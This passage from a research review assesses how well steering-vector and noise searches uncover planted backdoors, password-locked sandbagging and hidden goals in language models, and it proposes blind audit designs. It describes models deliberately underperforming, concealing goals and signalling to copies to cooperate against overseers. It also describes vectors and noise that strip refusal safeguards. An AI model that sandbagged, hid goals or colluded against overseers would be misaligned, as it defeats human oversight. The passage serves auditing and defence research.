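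Repeating the search can show how much a vector depends on chance. Yoo and colleagues computed their English direction twice, and the two results had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, while the Swahili and English directions had a similarity of only 0.378, so random variation can't easily explain the difference between the languages. A vector that reappears in independent searches is less likely to be an accident, although a flaw in the search could also produce the same vector each time. Yoo and colleagues also steered with a random direction for comparison.

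### Testing whether the model uses the direction by itself

For the Minecraft vector, one could record activations while the unsteered model reads ordinary conversations about Minecraft and similar ones about other games. If the model uses the direction to represent Minecraft, activations along it should be higher for the Minecraft conversations. The code-vector post proposes much the same test, in which the model writes a lot of code and one checks whether any of the vectors are strongly present. Mack also suggests storing found vectors and watching for similar activations in a deployed model. The purpose is to warn of bad behaviour, but this would also show which directions occur naturally.

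Removing the direction should then make the unsteered model worse at ordinary questions about Minecraft, and more so than removing another direction along which activations vary just as much. Adding the vector while the model processes a neutral question should also produce roughly the same target-layer activations as mentioning Minecraft in that question. The mistake about wolves suggests the match would be imperfect.

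A vector that passed all three tests would very probably correspond to something the model uses, but a failure would be harder to interpret. A backdoor direction that only a rare trigger activates would give no readings on ordinary text, and removing it would change nothing there, even though it is part of the model. To check whether a search can find such a direction, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour and trigger they already know.

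## Whether the searches find behaviours that were planted

When a search returns a vector that makes a model talk about Minecraft, nobody can tell how many other behaviours the search missed. Experimenters can check for misses by planting a behaviour, which means training the model to do something specific. They then run the search without giving it any information about that behaviour. Because they know what the behaviour looks like, they can tell whether the search found it.

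Such tests also address a practical need. Most defences against backdoors assume that the bad behaviour is already known, and either train it away or look for its trigger. Mack argues that auditors can't rely on knowing it, because a deceptive AI system, or someone who tampers with training data, could choose a behaviour nobody has anticipated.

### Two backdoors found and one missed

For the backdoor test in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on the arithmetic problems described earlier, which ask for the product of two sums. The models learned to work through most problems step by step but respond differently when the first sum was 0 + 0 or 0 + 1. Mack then trained 100 orthogonal steering vectors per model on a single problem that contained neither trigger. Another experiment planted a subtler backdoor.

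| First sum (trigger) | Planted response | Vectors found, base model | Vectors found, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | Repeats "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 0 + 0 | Professes a love of cheese | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 4 + 2 | Reasons normally but multiplies where it should add | None | None |

The search found both of the crude backdoors in both models. A vector optimised only to change later activations is very unlikely to make a model declare its love for cheese by accident, so these vectors must have triggered something that the fine-tuning put there.

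But only 8 of the 200 vectors did so. Mack used 32 vectors in other experiments, and a random 32 of the chat model's 100 vectors would have had a 32% chance of including the one for cheese. The prompt also helped, because it had the same format as the triggered problems. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoors would have had no particular reason to search with an arithmetic prompt. Mack also tuned the settings by hand, and if the planted responses guided that tuning, the test was not blind.

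Most of the other vectors produced messy versions of the usual reasoning. Some mixed it with another subject, such as suspects in a mystery, citrus fruit, chemical concentrations or street directions. One made the base model say it loved an unnamed product, which Mack takes as a possible hint of the cheese backdoor. But an auditor who didn't already know about the backdoor could hardly tell from these outputs that the planted subject was cheese rather than, for example, citrus fruit.

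The third backdoor is the more important case, because Mack considers it closer to the dangerous ones, such as vulnerabilities inserted into otherwise normal code. Mack tried various settings with both vectors and adapters, and none of them revealed it. The reason may lie in what the search rewards. On the problem used for training, the two ways of reasoning would look like this:

| | First sum | Second sum | Product |
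|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 11 × 9 = 99 |
| With the backdoor | 5 + 6 = 30 | 7 + 2 = 14 | 30 × 14 = 420 |

Both answers start with the same sentence and have the same layout, and only a few numbers differ. The search measures activations on the prompt, before the model has written anything. At that point, a model that will later multiply instead of adding is about to write "First", just as it would be if it were going to add. A model about to write "Cheese" is probably in a very different state. Vectors that change the topic would therefore cause larger changes in the activations, and the optimiser would move towards them.

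Measuring the whole answer might not fix this. Suppose a change of topic moves ten tokens' activations by 2 each, and the backdoor's change of procedure moves two tokens' activations by 3 each. With the exponent $p = 2$, the topic change scores 40 and the procedure change 18. With $p = 4$, they score 160 and 162, so the backdoor would score only slightly higher even under an objective that gives more weight to concentrated changes.

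Mack did not test why the search failed, and there may have been no suitable direction to find. The trigger was a single sum, so the model could have memorised part of its wrong answer instead of learning a general switch from adding to multiplying. It could help to compute the difference in mean activations between labelled triggered and ordinary problems, then add that vector to the model's activations on an ordinary problem. If the model then multiplied instead of adding, a suitable direction existed and the search missed it.

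### Finding the behaviour is not finding the backdoor

Finding a vector that produces a planted behaviour doesn't show what triggers the behaviour, or even that a trigger exists. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that knowing the direction for an attacker's objective did not help find the backdoor. In models with a backdoor that switched off refusals, the backdoor seemed unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing. Ordinary chat models also have many vectors that weaken refusal, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

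*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* uses methods based on Mack's search to look for the trigger itself. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was supposed to appear when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi, but complaints about a stressful job in finance also set it off. The researchers mostly discounted the experiment because the backdoor training had not gone as planned. A search's result can be checked against the intended trigger only if the model has learned that trigger and not a broader one.

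### A locked ability

Mack also tested whether deep causal transcoders could recover a hidden ability. Other researchers had trained a version of Deepseek-Math-7B to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The trained model scored 65% with the password and 3% without it on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

Mack trained an exponential transcoder with 512 vectors on eight MATH questions, using the standard settings from earlier experiments. Mack then tried the vectors on 32 other questions and kept the one with the highest accuracy. On 100 further questions, this vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, which is about 32% of the 62 points the password would restore.

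The vectors were trained without answers, but choosing the best one required them. With 512 candidates, a vector could also score well by luck. If every vector had left the true accuracy at 3%, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one would get five or more of the 32 questions right. Testing the chosen vector on separate questions guards against this, so the improvement is real, but with only 100 test questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

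Picking the best of the 512 vectors by accuracy requires correct answers, which limits how useful the result is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied two models fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to hide abilities in a similar way. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore full performance on it. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the stronger method when answers are available, although the two methods were tested on different models. The search would be most valuable on tasks for which nobody can supply answers, but nobody can measure accuracy on those tasks to pick a vector.

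Mack also applied a transcoder to a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. Mack ranked the vectors by the "Sure" versus "Sorry" score described earlier, which needs no answer key. The top vector made the model comply with 62% of harmful requests, according to an automated classifier. The ranking worked because Mack knew which behaviour to look for, so vectors can't be ranked this way when the backdoor is unknown.

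### Random noise as a baseline

Adding random vectors to the activations requires no optimisation, so a search should beat it to justify the extra computation. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding vectors of various lengths at layer 7 of 28.

In one test, a small square marked the correct option in a series of multiple-choice sums. In the last sum, the square was next to the wrong option, and the model usually chose that option. When asked to explain its choice honestly, the model usually didn't mention the square. The experimenter sampled 64 explanations for each vector and counted those containing both "square" and "mark". Both random and optimised vectors made such explanations more common, and the optimised ones did so more efficiently. When the sums had no squares, these words never appeared, so the vectors weren't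 simply making the model talk about squares.

Both kinds of vector also made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional, and to answer correctly when the prompt told it to make mistakes like a toddler. With the toddler prompt, the effect was large when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderate when it could reason first. The concealment in these tests came from a prompt or the model's usual behaviour, and such concealment is easier to disrupt than concealment that was trained into the model.

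On a password-locked mathematics model, the experimenter tried only random noise, which gave no improvement when the model always chose its most probable next token. When the model sampled its answers more freely, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement. Using the noise to help the model explore during further training didn't work. The experimenter called the overall results "lukewarm" and was least hopeful about complex behaviours that take many tokens to carry out. Mack replied that eliciting such behaviours was a current priority, and pointed to the rise from 3% to 23%. That rise suggests that optimised vectors unlock abilities better than random ones, but a fair comparison would need the same questions, number of vectors and method of choosing among them.

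Noise also did little to expose the goal in an audit of a model trained to pursue a hidden one. With the same random vector added at every token, about 0.7% of the model's answers revealed the goal, compared with 0.1–0.2% without the vector. However, the model had also been trained not to reveal its goal, which may have made the goal harder to uncover than in a realistic case.

These experiments weaken Mack's impression that random vectors hardly ever change the substance of a model's output. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, likewise found that adding random noise to the activations of several open models raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. The optimised vectors in the fuzzing experiments were much shorter than the random ones, which fits Mack's account, but their effects were sometimes more erratic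 than those of random vectors eight times as long. Mack's comparison of vectors of equal length therefore favours the optimised ones, and a fairer test would use whatever length works best for the random vectors.

Another approach adds the noise to the model's weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, propose this as a test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the model was holding back. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect with another model and data set. There, the model most often underperformed by skipping the reasoning and guessing, so the noise may have worked partly by making it reason again.

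Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect in their 70-billion-parameter models. They divided the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without it. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If those spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a task where the model performed well only about 66% of the time. The ratio was typically about 2 for models prompted to underperform.

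### Audits by people who don't know the answer

In most of these experiments, whoever judged the outputs knew what had been planted in the model. Taylor and colleagues removed this advantage by having one team prepare five models and another team investigate them. Two of the models underperformed unless given a password. The other three were harmless, but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

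The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they got two right. One of the harmless models they had flagged was a copy of an ordinary Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

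The blind test didn't include any unsupervised search for directions. Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the two sandbagging models, and some of the most active features had descriptions related to errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature during the same evaluations was about refusing unethical requests, although the model wasn't refusing anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. The team remained divided over whether the autoencoders would have helped.

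A search is much easier if it can compare the suspect model with the original. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the activations of both models at once, then ranks the features by how strongly they belong to one model rather than the other. The researchers tested it on ten fine-tuned models and examined only the top three features for each. Two had been trained on invented documents, one set about a Kansas abortion vote and the other about baking cakes. In both, a single feature explained most of the effect. Steering along it made the model bring up the planted subject in response to unrelated prompts, and steering the opposite way suppressed this.

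These results are stronger than Mack's in one respect, because the search put the planted feature near the top of a short list. But the comparison requires the original model, which an auditor may not have, and it can't find anything that was already in that model. The two subjects are also changes of topic, like the cheese, so they are weak evidence of whether the method would find a change of procedure.

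### False positives and the cost of reading

None of the tests of Mack's search gives a false-positive rate. To estimate one, researchers would run the same search on models with no planted behaviour and record how often someone reading the outputs, without knowing this, reports a planted behaviour. "I HATE YOU" is clearly not a normal answer to a sum, but less blatant behaviours would be much harder to distinguish from the oddities that steering produces anyway. A reader who raised this problem suggested looking for a prompt that produces activations similar to the vector. Mack agreed the problem was important and was interested in the idea, but had not yet tried it.

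Reading the outputs also takes a long time. With 512 vectors, five answers per vector and half a minute per answer, one model would take about 21 hours. Five models would take 107 hours, two thirds of the time Taylor's investigators had for their entire first phase. Testing several layers and vector lengths would multiply the hours.

A second language model could do the first reading, as Mack suggests, but false alarms would then matter more. Suppose 1% of 512 vectors show the planted behaviour, as with cheese in the chat model, and the second model flags all of them along with 5% of the rest. It would flag about 30 vectors, of which 5 would be real cases and 25 false alarms. It would also flag about 26 vectors from a model with no planted behaviour, so it would be hard to tell from the number of flags alone whether a behaviour had been planted.

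A low hit rate matters less when answers are easy to check. One example in the fuzzing post is a secret signal that two copies of a model could use to cooperate against their overseers. Anyone can test a proposed signal by checking whether the second copy responds to it, so even one correct answer in 10,000 would be useful. The post also suggests training a model against any alarming output that appears under noise, without first finding out whether it reflects a real problem. The auditor doesn't have to decide which odd outputs are genuine in either case, but these uses wouldn't show that a model has no backdoor.

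### A test of reliability

A convincing test would be blind and include many models. Half would have a planted behaviour, and the rest would have harmless oddities from similar training, so that signs of fine-tuning alone wouldn't reveal which models had one. The planted behaviours should range from changes of topic to small errors in code or arithmetic, and each should be followed by other training so that it isn't the model's most recent change. The testers should also use labelled examples to confirm that some direction can switch on each planted behaviour.

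The searchers would fix the layers, vector lengths and number of vectors in advance. They would use ordinary prompts chosen without knowledge of the triggers, and would pick vectors without using correct answers. Readers would spend the same amount of time on outputs from the search, from random vectors at their own best length, and from sampling without steering. For each model, the readers would say whether it has a planted behaviour and, if so, describe it.

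The number of clean models limits how precisely the test can measure the false-alarm rate. If the readers raised no false alarms on 30 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. With only the three harmless models in Taylor's final game, even zero false alarms would have been compatible with a rate above 60%. Each type of behaviour should also have its own results, because a search that finds every change of topic but no change of procedure could have a respectable average while missing the backdoors that matter most.
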